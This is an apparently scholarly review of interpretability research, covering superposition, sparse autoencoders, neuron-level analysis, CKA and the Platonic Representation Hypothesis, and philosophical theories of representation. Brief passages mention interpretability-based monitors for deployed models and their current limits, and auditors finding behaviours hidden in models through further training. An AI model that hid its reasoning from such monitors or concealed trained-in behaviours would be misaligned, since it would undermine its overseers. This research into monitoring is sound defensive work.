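| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 correctly identifies which properties are present for seven of the eight possible combinations. It fails only when all three are present, because their directions cancel out and the representation is the same as for a photograph with none of them. If each property occurs independently in one photograph in a hundred, all three occur together in one photograph in a million. Superposition therefore causes few errors when properties are rare, but many when they often occur together.

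Neither activation in this layer stands for one thing. The first is positive for cats and negative for cars and lamps, so someone who inspected it alone would find it hard to interpret. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere with one another.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks store properties this way, the directions are the parts worth naming, and somebody has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

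*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

*W*ₑ and *W*ₔ are tables of learned weights, and *b*ₑ and *b*ₔ are learned vectors. In the standard version, training minimizes

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity in *f*, so that only a few of its numbers are above zero for any one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of *W*ₔ is a direction in the original layer, and researchers call the set of columns a dictionary. They keep the columns at a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the numbers in *f* tiny and the columns very long, without bringing any more of those numbers to zero.

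For the two-dimensional layer, a dictionary with entries for cat, car and lamp works well. A photograph of a cat gives *f* = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). But suppose that cats on cars are common. Rebuilding their activation, (0.5, 0.87), exactly takes one unit of "cat" and one of "car", which adds 2λ to the loss. A fourth entry pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild it equally well and add only λ. Training a larger dictionary therefore favors an entry for "cat and car together", even though the layer represents that combination only through its separate cat and car directions. The loss measures how briefly a dictionary describes the activations, and the briefest description may not match the divisions that the network uses.

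A new dictionary entry has no label, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is most active and writes a short description, such as "legal contracts". To check the description, researchers commonly have another model use it to predict where the entry will be active in new text. This procedure tests what makes an entry active, but not how the entry's activity affects the network's output.

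### Three uses of "feature"

Researchers call dictionary entries "features", a word that already had several other meanings. In statistics, a feature is an input variable, such as metres east in the seedling data. The word can also mean a vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction, or the content that a vehicle stands for, such as a cat's whiskers.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, uses the word "feature" in all three ways. He describes a method that adjusts an image's pixels as changing the "input features". He then writes that networks that engineers reuse for new tasks "do not only learn spurious features, otherwise the learned features would not generalize". The spurious features are properties of the pictures, since his examples are colours, fabrics and backgrounds. The "learned features" seem to be parts of the network, because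 engineers carry them over to the new task and because he writes in the following sentence that they "capture" patterns in the data, which a background cannot do.

The two readings need different evidence. Successful reuse is good evidence that some parts of the network are useful for new pictures, but it doesn't show which properties those parts respond to. The common claim that a network has "more features than neurons" is ambiguous in the same way. The number of features depends on how finely people divide up the world if features are contents, and on how large a dictionary somebody chose to train if they are dictionary entries.

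A feature in the sense of a vehicle may not be a single direction. A discussion on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, allows that some features could have several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, might form a circle in a plane. The discussion puts more weight on features combining linearly, as cat and car do in the small example, and suggests that most methods would still work if some features had more than one dimension.

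### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a learned concept. The first, co-activation, is that the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, if part of a network represents addition, it should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network fail at sums it could do before.

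These conditions correspond roughly to decodable and used information, so the seedling network's distinction between east and west meets only the first.

Freiesleben accepts that networks learn some human concepts, but doubts that they store them in single units. A popular source of evidence that they do is activation maximization, in which a program alters an image step by step until the image activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The result varies with the starting image and the exact objective, and people who look for familiar concepts in strange pictures tend to find them. The method also does not take into account the unit's functional role.

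Network dissection, developed by David Bau and colleagues, is more systematic. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, textures and other concepts. Each outlined region is compared with the region where a unit is most active, and the score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben notes that a unit counted as a detector if its score exceeded just 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels (8/192 is about 0.042). Even the best examples shown reached only 0.30, which for regions of that size means sharing 46 pixels. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, a small fraction of units passed for any concept, and up to 37 units matched "airplane".

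The overlap was still better than chance, since Bau and colleagues found less of it after they mixed the units' activations. But it is weak support for calling a unit "the airplane unit", and the evidence on functional role is weaker. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study found that removing a unit reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would also do little harm, but the small effect of removing one doesn't support this guess. If the 37 units do similar work, the other 36 may make up for the loss of any one. The result counts against the idea that one unit carries the concept alone, but a group of units might still meet both conditions.

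Freiesleben also cites experiments by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes. Accuracy could improve with this term, and it fell when they encouraged selectivity instead. So networks can perform well without single-concept units, but the experiments don't establish whether ordinary training produces such units.

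### Testing the dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to avoid this problem by finding better parts than neurons. Several tests in 2025 gave reasons to doubt that the dictionary entries these autoencoders find are the network's own parts.

Two dictionaries for the same layer can differ substantially. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their entries. The other entries may still be meaningful, since each dictionary may have found a different part of a very large set of features. But neither dictionary can be treated as the inventory of what the layer contains.

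The entries also depend on the dictionary's size. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that larger dictionaries include entries for things that smaller ones miss, as well as more specific versions of entries the smaller ones already have. When they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first, it split an entry for Einstein into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Either level of detail might be useful, just as "cat and car" might be a useful entry in the small example, but the method gives no reason to call either one the basic unit.

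Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The usual summary scores, including how well the labels predict activity, often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones, possibly because text is already full of rare, separable things, such as individual words, and a random network preserves many of the differences between them. Some entries from trained models did clearly depend on learned computation, but an entry with a convincing label may reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the network learned. Li and colleagues needed an untrained Othello network as a control for the same reason.

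Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes built on dictionary entries with ordinary probes on 113 data sets. They chose conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts ought to help, such as few labelled examples or many wrong labels, but the dictionary probes had no consistent advantage. The result is disappointing for practical work, though dictionaries may still turn up concepts that nobody has thought to probe for.

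Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on these methods, changed its approach in the same year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods help.

### The return to neurons

Disappointment with dictionaries made neurons look better by comparison. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. These neurons are the hidden units in a transformer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which alternate with attention layers.

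The boldest argument came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the earlier view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to Inception v1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become standard. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In small versions, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while large ones have separate neurons for particular kinds.

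This is a good argument against superposition as the explanation for that network. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated things into the same neurons, the shortage should have remained, because the number of neurons and the data stayed the same. But the argument depends on the judgement that the new neurons are easy to interpret, which is mostly Cammarata's own.

He explains much of the remaining mixture as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's range grows during training from what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he similarly attributes the behaviour of the neuron for cat faces and car fronts to a V shape found in both.

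For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in such a model can be strongly positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Counting poles makes the result look slightly better than counting neurons would, since a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two successes.

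The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related, and says that the exact percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations to include. If "related" is defined broadly enough, almost any neuron would count as having one job. A neuron's name is more trustworthy when it implies a testable prediction. For example, if the old neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to V shapes on things other than cats and cars.

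### Predicting what a neuron will do

Cammarata's colleagues ran tests of this kind a few weeks later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few small subnetworks called experts. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then gave the descriptions to another model. That model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

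The 95 percent comes from an easy test, comparison with random text. Passages about Colorado are easier to tell from random passages than from passages about Utah. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, substituted the simulated activity, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. For strong activations, the simulations repaired 73 percent of what the researchers considered repairable. This test comes much closer to Freiesleben's second condition, because the description has to capture activity that the network depends on.

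Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that a neuron affects the model's predictions mainly through its strong activations, though they agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on a token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had an accurate name, the names would not explain how the model chose its next word.

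### A neuron for "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic asked what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas most earlier studies had asked what makes it active. A transformer passes a running vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to that stream. The activation can therefore change the size and sign of the contribution but not its underlying direction.

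Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the words the model goes on to produce, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. Shone and Dunlap also checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

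They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Bible, but it adds the same concept in both cases. An automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention John.

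The evidence supports naming the neuron for its function, "promotes the word 'John'", but not saying that it stands for a particular John or for anything about people with that name. The 1 percent figure and Cammarata's 90 percent also measure different things, because a neuron can be used for many unrelated subjects and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test.

Their results on facts partly support Freiesleben's view. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so for facts, the part that meets both of Freiesleben's conditions is more likely to be a group of neurons than a single one. People can often still interpret the individual neurons in the group, which generally represent concepts related to the fact.

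Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Linsefors thinks that adding superposition in the neurons would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers may need to separate overlapping features in the residual stream even when they don't need to do so in the neurons that write to it.

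### What the tools are trusted to do

Some researchers doubt that the return to neurons changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who found the "mine" and "yours" code in Othello-GPT, called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings.

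They were responding to the October essay. The tests published in November partly address Potts's criticism, but Hilton's objection concerns whole models, so better names for individual neurons do little to address it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

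Neurons have so far been useful in practice but not outstanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained with labels. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models by further training.

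Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into parts that people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a complete account has proved difficult and that practical tools have become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what went wrong. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on these tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

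## Shared representations: what similarity between networks shows

Researchers can compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. They can do this without first deciding what the parts of either network are. This is useful because a neuron in one network usually has no obvious counterpart in another, and the layers being compared may have different numbers of neurons. In this work, a network's "representation" is in effect the pattern of similarities among its activations for a set of inputs, and a "shared representation" is a pattern that two networks have in common.

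### Four photographs and three networks

Suppose three networks each have a layer of two units, and all of them receive photographs of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus. Their activations are:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Dog | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| Car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| Bus | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, −2.2) |

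We can measure how similarly a network represents two photographs by multiplying their matching activations and adding the results. For A, the cat and the dog score 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, the cat and the car −3, and the cat and the bus −5. For B, the cat and the dog score −3, the cat and the car 3, and the cat and the bus again −5. The full table of these numbers for one network is its kernel, *K*.

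Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. With *k* = 1, network A pairs the cat with the dog and the car with the bus, while network B pairs the cat with the car and the dog with the bus, so their overlap is 0.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole kernels:

CKA = Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / √[Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*_B(*i*, *j*)²].

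The sums run over all 16 pairs of photographs, including each photograph paired with itself. Researchers first subtract each unit's average activation, which is already zero here. For A and B, the numerator is 128 and the denominator is 272, so CKA is 0.47. A score of 1 would mean that the kernels are identical except for scale.

A score of 0.47 is no better than chance here. If we shuffle B's rows, so that its activations for the bus might be compared with A's for the cat, the average score over all 24 possible orders is 0.49.

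C's kernel is identical to A's, so the two networks score 1 on both measures, but their units are quite different. A's first unit separates animals from vehicles and its second separates the smaller of each kind from the larger, while each of C's units mixes the two distinctions. C's activations are A's rotated by about 53 degrees, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that CKA ignores rotations and overall changes of scale. B's units, by contrast, make the same distinctions as A's, but with different strengths.

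A low score doesn't mean two networks behave differently either. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear output layer can compensate for any reversible linear change in the activations it receives. Networks A and B could therefore give exactly the same answers.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about shared representations comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and data. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. The strong models had much more similar representations than the weak ones.

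They also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in the vision model and of its caption in the language model. The score was the average overlap between the two sets. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with the vision models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, scored higher with the language models than the other vision models did, but its score fell after further training on image labels alone.

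The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that between one and two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give just under 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs in the test, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", which it calls the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. The paper gives three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

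A mathematical argument shows what the endpoint could be. Imagine a world of separate events, in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, and under some further conditions, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* becomes

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant.

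Here *f* gives the activations, *P*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs, and *P*(*a* | *b*) is how often it occurs near *b*. If snow is four times as common near sledges as it is overall, the similarity between snow and sledges is log 4 plus the constant. Replacing each image with its caption doesn't change how often events occur together, so a network trained on captions would learn the same kernel as one trained on images. In a small real example, Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement of colours from language models as from the way colours occur together in images. This arrangement resembled the way people perceive colours.

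Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models. They also accept that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and that researchers' shared preferences may explain some of the similarity.

### Larger models and chance similarity

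Some of these measures can give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the width and number of the models' layers.

The effect of width appears in a formula that Shi and colleagues give for the average CKA after shuffling *n* inputs:

chance CKA = √(*D*_A × *D*_B) / (*n* − 1).

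*D* measures how many dimensions the activations effectively spread over. It is the square of the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. For both A and B, *D* is 20²/272, or about 1.47, and dividing by 3 gives the 0.49 found by shuffling. Wider layers tend to have a larger *D*, which raises the chance score unless researchers also use more inputs. Chance overlap between nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on network size.

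Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by coincidence. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took as a threshold τ the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded, and converted the raw score *s* to

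corrected score = max[0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)].

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, for example, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on how far apart neighbours were, even at short distances.

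Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they place near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since networks that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. The main evidence from 2024 still holds after the correction, because Huh and colleagues relied on nearest-neighbour overlap, but the correction removes much of the support for the stronger claim that whole arrangements are converging.

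### How far the remaining agreement extends

An input's ten nearest neighbours resemble it more closely when there are more inputs to choose from. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may include other kinds of vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of collection size by using up to 15 million image-caption pairs. The overlap between the neighbours chosen by a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers set the number of neighbours, *k*, to 1 percent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

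Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. They also found that recent language models don't continue the upward trend when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, though they partly continue it when the tests are closer to text prediction.

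In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. For each model, they connected all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total distance, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also rose with model ability after the correction. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, scores fell and the trend flattened. In Shi and colleagues' tests, about 88 percent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

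Shi and colleagues also question whether the correction shows that the CKA trend was spurious. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends largely on the pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the best-matching pair. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. These trends are fragile, since two of the families had only three sizes each, and scaling the activations differently reversed the trends in a third family for both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. It is therefore still unclear whether whole arrangements are converging.

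### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with the same output can have different internal representations, even if strong models tend to have similar ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced new variants from them. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's position into a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can also draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture.

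One line of breeding produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The images from the two networks look identical.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, some weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, but every weight in the trained network only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one regularity in separate pieces,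 and "entangled", because things that should vary independently affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem.

The trained network might look disordered only because its units are a rotated version of tidier ones, as C's are of A's. Kumar and colleagues checked other directions in the activations and changed many weights together, and the disorder remained. A more serious limit is that each network draws only one picture, which was originally the bred network's output. Visitors, who tend to like symmetry, had chosen that network's ancestors by eye, so the comparison favoured a network with a simple way of drawing a symmetrical skull.

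It is also unclear which feature of Picbreeder made the difference. Its networks started small and grew, they produced symmetric images long before the skull, and nobody set the skull as a target. When earlier researchers gave the same evolutionary algorithm a target picture, it produced larger networks than the visitors had, which suggests that the lack of a target mattered. But *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reports more regular patterns from ordinary training towards a target. The researchers trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained without this reward, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's structure better. On a set of arithmetic problems, the same method let a transformer solve unseen cases after about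 a twelfth of the usual training steps.

The evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have either unified the procedures or learned more of them, and its answers alone can't show which.

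The skull example shows that two networks can produce the same output without sharing a representation. It doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts convergence among networks that have to perform many tasks, because drawing one skull is a single task.

### What a shared pattern stands for

Even a perfect similarity score would not show what the shared pattern represents. Suppose that every animal in the training photographs was on grass and every vehicle was on asphalt. Networks A and C could then both be grouping photographs by the ground, and both would group a photograph of a car on a lawn with the animals. Their score would still be 1, because it measures how similarly the networks group photographs, not whether either network groups animals correctly.

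Landau and Keren make this argument against the Platonic hypothesis. If a "dog" state stands for dogs, it must count as an error when a horse triggers it, but nothing in a kernel makes it an error. They conclude that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the internal states that carry content, explain how these states contribute to success and failure at a task, and show what later parts of the network do with them.

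The argument is sound, but the work of Gröger and colleagues supports it less than Landau and Keren suggest. Landau and Keren say it shows that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and properties of the world. But Gröger and colleagues measured chance similarity between two networks, and did not test what either network's activations stood for. Their correction makes similarity scores more trustworthy, but no more informative about what the activations represent.

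How much this criticism affects the Platonic hypothesis depends on what "reality" means. The mathematical argument needs only a set of events and how often they occur together. Huh and colleagues say that an event can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On this modest reading, which Landau and Keren also recognize, two models can share statistical structure without our deciding what their states stand for. The criticism applies when Huh and colleagues go further and liken convergence to the view that successful sciences approach the truth. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that researchers have also not agreed on what models would converge to, and that similarity depends on the inputs as well as the models.

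Vision and language models agree on broad categories far more than chance would predict, which is good support for the modest reading at that level. Part of the reason may be that people photograph and write about many of the same things. The evidence that networks converge on a single statistical model is much weaker, since agreement between vision and language models fades for finer distinctions. Researchers could learn more about what the shared pattern represents by choosing inputs that separate the possible explanations, such as cars on lawns, and by editing the pattern in both networks to see whether their answers change in the same way.

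## Philosophical accounts compared on the eight cases

Landau and Keren's objection to the Platonic hypothesis assumes that a state can represent dogs only if it could also be wrong about them. Not every philosopher accepts this, so two people can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it represents anything. Philosophical accounts of representation also answer different questions. Ward (2026) notes that William Ramsey separates the question of what makes a physical state function as a representation from the questions that arise once we assume it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* likewise distinguishes what makes a state a representation from what gives it its content. Other philosophers ask whether a whole trained network represents its target, and the answer depends partly on how scientists use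 the network.

### When every activation counts

Many machine learning researchers call any internal activation of a network a representation. Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, explains how people can come to use a word this loosely. He was criticizing connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models the mind with neural networks. Cognitive scientists often define their subject as the study of internal representations, so a theory without any may not count as cognitive. Ramsey thinks this has led theorists to stretch the word until it covers almost anything that responds to the input and plays some part in the processing. The representational theory of mind then becomes the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he calls "utterly vacuous". He objects to this usage because a theory could hardly fail to have representations under it, but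 he does not deny that brains contain them.

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* extends this charge to machine learning. Ramsey's explanation fits less well there, because engineers don't need the word to make their work respectable. They use it as a name for a vector, which is harmless unless someone uses the name to explain what a model does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a model that reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and outputs that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", the model outputs that the doctor was unwell. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. This has to mean more than that the model produced some activations between input and output, since that would also be true of a model that treated doctors as women.

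Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that trained networks meet a stricter standard anyway. A photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey, so the number of possible images of that size is 256 to the power of about 1.5 million. No system could store an answer for each, so one that recognizes cats in new photographs must have internal states that track the structure of the world. This is a good argument against pure memorization, but it doesn't identify which states track that structure or what any of them stands for.

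Yetman also treats memorization as the main rival explanation, and describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that tests it. They gave a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, such as (255, 165, 0) for orange, and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34 percent of the time. The score was 36 percent when they reassigned the names so that the codes had unfamiliar names but the colours kept their relative positions, and 13 percent when they assigned names at random. A model that had only memorized pairs of codes and names should have failed on the reassigned colours, so this one apparently used the arrangement of the colours. The scores are low, but they show that the claim that a model represents the colour space can be tested against a real alternative.

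### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and an activation vector must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. She presents these as components that many theories share, and gives a test for each.

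To test for information, a researcher checks whether a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on. To test for use, the researcher edits the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while the readings of probes for other properties change little. The output should then get worse in the way we would expect from losing that property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If the edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has changed something else.

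The test for misrepresentation starts with a model's wrong answer. Harding imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, its original state had misrepresented the word. The main Othello edits instead changed a correct board representation to an incorrect one, so they don't show that a mistaken board causes the network's occasional illegal moves.

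Yetman gives four conditions under which a system's internal state represents some feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Information here means mutual information, which for a state *R* and a feature *z* is

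*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*).

*H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about the feature, and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If half of a set of photographs show dogs, the uncertainty about whether a given one does is 1 bit. If a "dog" state correctly indicates whether a dog is present for 90 percent of the photographs with dogs and 90 percent of those without, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information. Yetman requires only that the information be greater than zero, and almost any state carries some information about almost anything.

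The account's verdicts depend mostly on the other conditions, as Yetman illustrates with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, which its owner can exploit by navigating with it, but not by using it to soak up spilled milk. It also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the available ink, because nothing the owner does depends on the information about the ink. The seedling network's record of east and west also fails to count as a representation, because nothing in the network's output depends on it.

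Harding and Yetman disagree about whether an account of representation should include misrepresentation. Harding includes it because a good account should explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, similarly argue that learning from mistakes requires it. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them.

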